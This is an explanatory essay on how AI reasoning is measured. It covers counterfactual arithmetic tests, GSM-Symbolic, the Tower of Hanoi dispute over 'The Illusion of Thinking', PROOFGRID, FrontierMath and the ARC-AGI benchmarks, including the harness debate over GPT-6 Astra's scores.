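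Private items prevent that kind of recall, but a model may still have learned a procedure that works only for the usual version of a task. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, the same sum is 100, because there is no digit 9 and nine is written "10". The right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, also makes nine, which gives 100. Someone who understands carrying can do both sums, while a system that has learned only the usual case will answer 89 both times.

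Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tests on this principle, keeping the reasoning the same and changing the conditions. For example, models had to add in base nine, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and work with a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, the leading models of early 2023. All four did consistently worse under the changed conditions, and in arithmetic some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

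A model could fail such a test because it misunderstood the instructions, so Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes after a given one in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the main task. Showing the models up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Base nine may simply be harder than base ten, so the most telling comparison is among the unusual bases. The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so those appear more often in text. It is hard to see why a system that had learned addition in general would do better in base 8 than in base 9.

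Even so, the models usually did better than chance under the changed conditions, and models that did better on the usual tasks also tended to do better on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They also suspect that people would manage the changed tasks given enough time, but they did not test any people.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a smaller change, varying the names and numbers in 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. They made 50 variants of each problem, which gave them 50 versions of the 100-question test. For 21 of the 25 models they tested, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

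GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes how much a model's score varied between versions of the test. The gap between best and worst was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google. This gap is weaker evidence of recall than it looks. If a model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 100-question tests will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart by luck alone. The drop in scores from the original problems to the variants is better evidence, since luck would not so consistently favor the originals.

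In another experiment, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem asking how many apples Ana bought might mention that three were bruised. Models' scores fell by as much as 65 percent. This is a serious failure, though perhaps not a failure of deduction. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a child who subtracts the bruised apples may be reasoning correctly from a wrong guess about what the teacher wants.

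These results come from models that developers have long since replaced. Even in 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, showed a negligible drop on the variants. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, judged that models were becoming harder to trick and better at novel problems. Yang and colleagues tested some later models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on their generated grids, and reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on most tasks. The reasoning model QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, by more than 20 points on average.

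Accuracy still fell when Yang and colleagues made the items more complex but kept the same rule. They infer that a model whose accuracy falls this way may not have understood the rule. But people who understand multiplication also make more mistakes with longer numbers. In June 2025, a much louder argument began over whether mistakes on long problems show a lack of reasoning.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

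Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted problems whose difficulty they could increase step by step. They chose four puzzles, and two of them, the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, caused most of the argument. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there.

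"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of different sizes, and compared some of them with similar models that did not reason at length. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the other models matched or beat them on the smallest ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, models began to fail at about eight disks.

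Two further findings seemed to show that difficulty alone did not explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. The models also did no better when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain level of complexity, though they acknowledged that puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning.

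The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote largely with the AI model Claude Opus. It argued that the models had reached limits on output length. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a solution with up to 12 disks. The collapse came well before that, which Lawsen explained by claiming that models stop early because they treat the full list as too long. He also asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

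Lawsen later described his reply as a joke full of errors, according to the news site The Decoder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, used this to dismiss the reply in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the reply also contained a correct objection, which other researchers raised too. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the Apple team tested such puzzles and counted every one as a failure.

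One of them was Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He repeated the Tower of Hanoi experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With nine or more disks, the model typically wrote that the solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct method, and then gave a wrong list of moves without working it out. That would explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, but not why they already had trouble with eight disks.

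Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether answer length explained the failures, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, so answer length cannot be the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth endlessly.

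Their River Crossing results were very different. When they used only solvable puzzles, the model handled 100 pairs in a four-seat boat. That puzzle is long but easy, because it can be solved in 197 crossings by repeatedly sending two pairs across and having one pair bring the boat back. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

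*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for why models fail at the Tower of Hanoi as disks are added. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes *n* moves with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per move, it would solve five disks 73 percent of the time, eight disks 8 percent of the time, and ten disks almost never. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

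They then built a system that asks a language model for one move at a time, in a separate call for each, and repeats the question until one answer leads by *k* votes. It also throws out answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format. If all the wrong votes go to the same move, the right move wins with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* at 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions. The system solved a puzzle of over a million moves without an error, and it did not need a reasoning model. Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result owes more to the harness than to the models. But it is hard to argue that a model fundamentally cannot do something that it can do with enough double-checking.

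A constant error rate doesn't fit everything the Apple team saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12. Perhaps it was no longer working out the moves, as Chan observed. *LEAD*, a 2026 study, tries to separate the possible causes. It supplies the best strategy in the prompt and asks for both the next move and the resulting position, so a tester can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in tracking the disks.

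The Apple team's River Crossing results for six or more pairs are worthless. Their Tower of Hanoi results still support a narrower claim, that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure in writing, even when they were given the procedure. Chan accepts this, but thinks he would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves and would write a program instead, as the models can. According to Chan, Marcus thinks a system should be able to do such things reliably to count as AGI. Chan replies that nobody has to judge a language model without its tools. They disagree partly about whether to test models with their tools. A tester should let an AI product run code when testing whether it can solve the puzzle, but not when testing how reliably the model follows a procedure.

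### A test built to resist recall

Arkoudas and Batzoglou exclude the Tower of Hanoi from their own benchmark, PROOFGRID, because they think it tests bookkeeping more than reasoning. They chose proofs in formal logic because they wanted short problems that require no subject knowledge and have no standard method that a model could turn into a program. A simple example would be proving "not A" from "if A then B", "if B then C" and "not C". The letters stand for nothing, so knowing facts about the world doesn't help.

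PROOFGRID has 15 tasks. In some, the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one, restores hidden parts or fills in a missing step. The model writes in a simplified notation whose rules fit into a short prompt, and a program checks the proof line by line. The program allows small slips in notation and looks for the first real error. Otherwise, a model could fail because of a misplaced symbol even if its reasoning was correct.

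Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran 24 models released from late 2024 onward. They compare three of them on a PROOFGRID proof-writing task and on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems marked by the final answer:

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | PROOFGRID proof-writing task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 |

These models score almost the same on MATH-500 but very differently on PROOFGRID. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 percent and its smaller o4-mini scored 6 percent, even though o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5 percent on the 2025 AIME. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say these results better match the experience of users who find that impressive benchmark scores don't carry over to difficult practical work. They also report that the best recent systems do well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the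 hardest ones.

Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step that they correctly rejected when shown it by itself. A test that marks only final answers would miss this. A model can therefore detect a logical error and still make it in the middle of a proof, so testing how well it checks proofs may give a quite different picture of its reasoning from testing how well it writes them.

PROOFGRID still measures some things besides reasoning, such as how well a model learns an unfamiliar notation and how carefully it follows it. Its scores are also easier to raise through training than through recall. A developer could generate any number of logic problems, check the proofs automatically and use them for reinforcement learning. Scores would then rise, and finding out whether the models had become better at reasoning or only at this kind of proof would take another kind of test. Arkoudas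 and Batzoglou also describe their tasks as tests of fluid intelligence. That is reasonable insofar as the problems don't depend on facts, but logic courses teach procedures for many of them.

### Exams for experts

FrontierMath, from the research organization Epoch AI, takes the opposite approach and requires a great deal of knowledge. The first three of its four tiers range from advanced undergraduate to research-level mathematics, and Tier 4 is harder. A program can check the answers. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that teams of human mathematicians averaged about 19 percent in a competition on part of the benchmark, and that o4-mini later scored about 22 percent on the same part.

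When Epoch AI launched the 50-problem Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI had published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. The corrections fixed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors cannot account for most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers listed, a perfect solver would have scored about 58 percent, and the best model of July 2025 scored about 5 percent.

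It is less clear how much of the rise was due to reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give a simple example of how knowledge can replace reasoning. Suppose a problem asks whether two colors are enough to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A solver could try to work out a coloring. But by a known theorem, two colors are enough exactly when the network has no loop with an odd number of points, so a solver who knows the theorem only has to look for such a loop. Research mathematics has thousands of theorems like this, and a model may know more of them than any one mathematician. Also, when a problem is graded only on the final number, a solver who guesses the right pattern gets full marks without proving it.

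Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge even more heavily. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released it in January 2025, with 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects. It includes only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. The best models at first scored below 10 percent, and in November 2025 Google reported 37.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. One question asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic script. Answering it depends mostly on knowing Palmyrene rather than on reasoning.

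A rising score on Humanity's Last Exam may come from better reasoning, wider knowledge or both. This mixture may be an advantage for someone who wants to know whether AI can help experts, because experts also combine knowledge with reasoning. But it makes the exam a poor choice for measuring reasoning on its own.

### Whether the process or the result should count

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to reach a novel goal. By this definition, a system that gives a right answer is not reasoning if it remembered the answer or imitated steps it had already seen. The definition also makes novelty part of reasoning, so a student who has done dozens of proofs by induction might not count as reasoning when she writes another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou have a different argument for judging the process. Mathematicians accept a claim because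 of its proof, not because it holds in the cases they have tried, and they reject a faulty proof even if its conclusion is right.

Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it accomplishes. Chan gives reasons not to worry much about how it does so. People catch balls without solving the equations of motion, and most mathematicians work largely by intuition. He thinks any mind with limited time relies on rules of thumb that have worked before, and that the interesting question is how well those rules carry over to new cases. On this view, memorizing and generalizing are two ends of a scale, which is close to what Wu and colleagues concluded from their experiments.

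Results can also reveal a good deal about how a model reaches its answers. Wu and colleagues inferred from a model's answers in base nine, without looking inside it, that its skill in base ten was partly specific to base ten. A tester who distrusts a high score can often do the same by changing the numbers, the rules or the length of the problem. If the score holds up under all of these changes, it will probably also hold up in similar cases outside the test, so whether the system "really" reasons matters much less for predicting its performance.

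Judging a model's reasoning process is hard because a tester usually sees only the text the model writes. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier studies that found discrepancies between models' written reasoning and their final answers. PROOFGRID avoids part of this problem by checking the proof itself, whose validity does not depend on how the model found it. The proof is still a result, but it is much harder to get right by luck than a yes-or-no answer.

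How an AI system reaches its answer matters most when nobody already knows the answer. Benchmarks have answer keys, but an engineer asking whether a new bridge design will hold has none, nor does a mathematician working on an open research problem. Until the bridge is built, the engineer can only check the system's argument.

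## Solving unfamiliar problems

Adding in base nine differs only slightly from adding in base ten. Some researchers would go much further and test AI only on problems it could not have prepared for, because they think intelligence mostly consists of coping with such problems. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI, which grew out of an argument François Chollet made in 2019, when he was a researcher at Google.

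### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task as much as they like by writing their own knowledge into the program or giving it more training data. His example is a program that responds to each new situation in a video game with the move it has stored for the most similar situation. Since a video game can produce unlimited data, such a program could play very well, but it couldn't play a different game.

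Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things too. In the 1970s, the AI pioneer Allen Newell hoped that work on chess programs would lead to machines with broad abilities, because human players use planning, perception and several kinds of learning. Instead, it led to programs that could play chess but lacked those broad abilities. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a machine, and that a test for machines should measure how efficiently they acquire new skills.

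He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people want only one particular task done. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays has no reason to care whether the software could learn chess. This exception matters to forecasters because software can take over a job using skill its developers built into it, even if it couldn't learn a different job.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had and how far the test departs from the practice. In simplified form,

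intelligence = average over tasks of [(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)].

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it, and each possible course of training by its probability. Apart from skill, Chollet measures the terms against the shortest program that solves the task:

- **Skill** is how well the system performs the task after practice.
- **Priors** are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before it practices.
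- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice. Repeating something it has already learned adds nothing.
- **Generalization difficulty** is the fraction of the solution that is still missing, given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero.

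Suppose two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, each reaching a skill of 1. The first has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, and faces a difficulty of 0.6, so it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second started with much more relevant knowledge. Its priors are 0.7, its experience is 0.1 and the difficulty is only 0.2, so it scores 0.2/(0.7 + 0.1), or 0.25. By this measure the first system is six times as intelligent, although both play equally well.

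Chollet thinks human intelligence is itself specialized. Unlike Legg and Hutter, who want a universal scale, he thinks a test should compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. This avoids the problem of the accountant's office, because testers can give office work as much weight as they like.

In practice, a tester can measure skill, and can roughly estimate experience by counting the examples or moves a system needs. The other two terms, starting knowledge and generalization difficulty, are much harder to measure. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly. To measure the starting knowledge of a model trained on much of the web, a tester would also have to know how much of each solution the model had already picked up from that text. Generalization difficulty depends on starting knowledge, so it is unknown too.

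In 2019, Chollet considered it impractical to measure prior knowledge fully. He recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, and wrote that a system should not take a test if it has more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Read strictly, this rule would probably exclude most of the comparisons between people and language models that later made his tests famous.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one.

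### The grid puzzles

Chollet published the formula with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles gives about three pairs of colored grids as examples. Yang and colleagues later used the same format for their generated grids, but almost every puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has its own rule.

The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people seem to have from birth. It includes the following:

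- Objects hold together and continue to exist when something hides them.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small quantities can be counted, compared and added.
- Things have shapes and positions, such as inside or outside a border.

The test contains no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with the same prior knowledge, so that testers would not need to measure it. He conceded that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate.

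For a human baseline, he reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. Ordinary people find the test harder. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) cites an average human score of 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, which are somewhat easier than the private ones.

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best scores stayed at roughly that level until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three versions. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached about 54 percent, helped by extra training on each puzzle's examples during the test. Then Chollet and his colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's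 reasoning model o3, which scored 76 percent at its low setting and 88 percent when it reasoned for longer. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough".

By then he had co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but requires solvers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. More than 400 people without special training tried the puzzles, to make sure humans could solve all of them. A puzzle took them about five minutes on average, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent at about 20 cents per puzzle. Nobody reached the 85 percent needed for the grand prize, though competitors had to work with limited computing power. Larger commercial models improved quickly enough that a year later the foundation cited their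 progress on ARC-AGI-2 as proof that AI had become good at reasoning.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The lamp puzzle described earlier could be one of these games if the player also had to guess that the aim was to light all the lamps.

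The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities that the games test:

- **Exploration** is getting information by acting, such as pressing a button to see what happens.
- **Modeling** is turning what one has seen into a general account that predicts what the next press will do.
- **Goal-setting** is working out what to aim for without instructions.
- **Planning and execution** is choosing a series of moves that leads to the goal, and changing it when something unexpected happens.

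The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. After the easy opening level, a player who presses keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The designers also checked whether one program could play two games while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar. The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, 55 of them for testing commercial models.

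The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a testing center in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, though a typical person might well fail at many of them.

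### How the efficiency score works

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level. The baseline for a level comes from the people who finished it. The foundation ranks them by number of actions and takes the person in the middle (the third of five, for example). The score for the level is then

(baseline actions / AI's actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI also needs 10, it scores 100 percent. If it needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25 percent, and if it needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 percent. The foundation squares the ratio because it thinks an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person does not deserve half marks. The last case would not arise in official tests, because the foundation saves money by stopping a model after five times the human number of actions.

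Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. An AI that finishes the first three levels as efficiently as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent. It is debatable whether the first AI is more intelligent, and someone who wanted to know whether an AI can finish a job would probably prefer the second.

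An AI that needs fewer actions than the baseline gets extra credit, which can make up for inefficiency on another level of the same game. The report gives the maximum score for a level as 115 percent, but its formula squares the 1.15, which would allow about 132 percent. Either way, no game can contribute more than 100 percent to the total.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can run programs or write pages of reasoning before each move without affecting its score. Of the quantities in Chollet's formula, the efficiency score measures skill and one part of experience but leaves out priors. The designers rely on the games' novelty to keep priors small.

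A score of 100 percent is also well above what an average person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the foundation's records of human play to estimate that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it, while the average also includes people who got stuck.

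### Two scores for one model

At launch, the best commercial model on the private games was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50 percent. Two newer models scored lower, at 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness.

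The foundation had at first wanted as little harness as possible, reasoning that a clever harness contains the intelligence of the people who built it. Its official test supplied no tools and gave every model the same short prompt, which said that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses with three of the public games in mind, and the foundation tried them on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with and without the harness.

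The foundation concluded that hand-made harnesses help with games their makers have seen and not with unfamiliar ones. The example does not fully fit this conclusion, because TR87 is not among the three games that the *ARC-AGI-3* report lists as known to the researchers. The harness may have suited only one of the two games. But a score of 97.1 percent on one game did not predict how the same model and harness would do on the other.

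In July, OpenAI published a different complaint. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

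Neither setting contains any advice about playing games, but some other harnesses do. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 percent for the same model on the same public games, in a harness that instructs the model to write a program simulating the game and to correct it whenever a prediction fails. Building a model of the game is one of the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test, so the instruction tells the AI part of what it should work out for itself. Scores on the public games are weak evidence anyway. To show this, the foundation released software that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves.

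When Astra came out, the foundation tested it on private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds the score with no reasoning:

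| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning helped a great deal. It also lowered the cost of the test, from about $48,000 at medium effort to about $26,000 at maximum, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, extra reasoning made almost no difference, and the best run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

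OpenAI promoted the 99.9 percent score. TNW objects that many reports, including its own, compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 percent, and the difference is still a very large improvement in a few months.

However, the higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. A person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move. A model in the Standard harness has to rely on notes, so its score partly reflects how well it writes them, which has more to do with memory than with solving unfamiliar problems. The foundation's original objection to harnesses is also weak here, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy and uses features that any OpenAI customer can turn on. The adapter's main disadvantage is that companies design such features for their own models, so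 the scores compare whole products. The foundation now plans to publish both results side by side.

If OpenAI's estimate for the average tester is right, either of the disputed scores means that Astra plays unfamiliar games of this kind better than most people do. Even the lower score, 62.7 percent, is above the estimate, and Astra achieved it on private games that are harder than the public ones.

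### Whether a format can stay unfamiliar

The details of the private games were new to Astra, but the type of game may not have been. The grid puzzles have already had this problem. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC or colors. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colors ARC uses for those digits. Its training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

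This doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, since training on similar ones would have been enough. As with PROOFGRID's proofs, a developer can generate similar puzzles, check solutions automatically and train a model on the correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, a new one is likely to resemble one the model was trained on. The foundation believes that this has happened with both sets of grid puzzles, whether or not developers intended it.

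Chollet warned in 2019 that a good benchmark should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will. His puzzles no longer meet that condition. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes thousands of them by combining a scene, a way of selecting objects in it, and a change to make to them. In one puzzle the solver might have to recolor everything inside a rectangle, and in the next, everything above it.

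ARC-AGI-3 is meant to prevent this. Only a few easy games are public, and the private ones have different mechanics. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of home-made games with unexplained rules. The foundation wants its official scores to discount such training as far as possible, but it cannot reliably detect it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of Astra's result, if any, comes from such training rather than from intelligence as Chollet defines it.

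Even if OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, the model may have learned something useful. With enough practice on unexplained games, a player should get better at exploring, testing guesses and noticing what has changed, and these habits could help well beyond the benchmark. Testing the model on very different unfamiliar tasks would show whether they do. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is mildly encouraging, but it is only one example, and the game is a sequel to one that many people have written about.

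### Rules the test makers did not intend

A solver can also get a puzzle right without finding the rule the puzzle's maker intended. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the puzzles are easier than those in ARC-AGI-1, which might have been too hard to be useful for research.

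Beger and colleagues gave 480 of these puzzles to three reasoning models and asked each model for a rule as well as an answer. They presented the grids as numbers and, separately, as images. They compared the results with data from people, who had seen the grids as images. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at medium reasoning effort, without programming tools.

| Solver | Grids as numbers (%) | Grids as images (%) |
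|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 |
| People | – | 73.0 |

On the number grids, o3 did slightly better than people, but the models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by color number, and remove the first two. This rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the color numbers that appeared least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right.

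With images, by contrast, the models often described the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid, partly because they misjudged its size. Accuracy alone would therefore underestimate the models' grasp of the concepts with images and overestimate it in the other format.

The comparison with people isn't quite even. People saw colors rather than numbers, so they could not have made Gemini's mistake, and the earlier study recorded their rules only when their answers were right. A model also may not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle, although its answer followed from the rule in over 90 percent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. They do not treat unintended rules as errors, but such a rule may stop working on the next grid.

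Mondorf and colleagues tested for this in November 2026, using ten new grids for every puzzle instead of one to three. They made 1,600 puzzles based on the ConceptARC concepts and tried them on eight reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

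If a model either found the right rule or missed it, those two percentages would be about the same. If its mistakes were spread randomly across the grids, it would get all ten right only about 1 percent of the time. The actual result is between these two cases. The models seem to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles, and for many others a rule that worked on only some of the grids, or one they could not apply consistently. They did best with concepts such as "center" and worst with counting, ordering and telling whether things are the same. These were fairly small models, so Astra might do much better.

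Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles with the same operation, such as moving or recoloring objects, had similar representations even when their rules differed a great deal. The representations were less similar for puzzles that shared a concept like "inside and outside." The models had apparently formed general ideas, but not the ones used to group the puzzles in ConceptARC. This is a weakness if ConceptARC's concepts carry over better to new problems than the models' own ideas do, which the study does not settle.

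### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

On the day it published Astra's scores, the foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. This position follows from how the foundation makes its tests, though it may look like moving the goalposts. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes each version of the benchmark as meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers build each test around something that people do easily and current AI does badly. When AI passes, it has overcome one known weakness, and the designers look for another.

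The same reasoning applies to low scores. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although programmers were already using them for much of their work. A forecaster who treated the benchmark as a measure of intelligence in general would have badly underestimated those models and might overestimate Astra now.

The games also cover only a small part of what people learn. In human testing, the median successful attempt took about eight minutes. Becoming a nurse or an electrician takes years and involves language, other people and tools that can injure someone. ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether a system could learn a job like that as efficiently as a person.

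In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level performance on his original ARC puzzles could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative, compared it to Newell's hopes for chess, and acknowledged that nobody had yet established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test. After o3 did well on the puzzles, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questioned whether they were suitable for measuring intelligence and stated in its subtitle that o3 is not AGI.

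The foundation credits the first two versions with signaling the arrival of reasoning models, which soon made AI much more useful for programming. But in March 2026 it wrote that these models still worked well only where they had plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check their answers, which is far from learning most tasks from a few examples.

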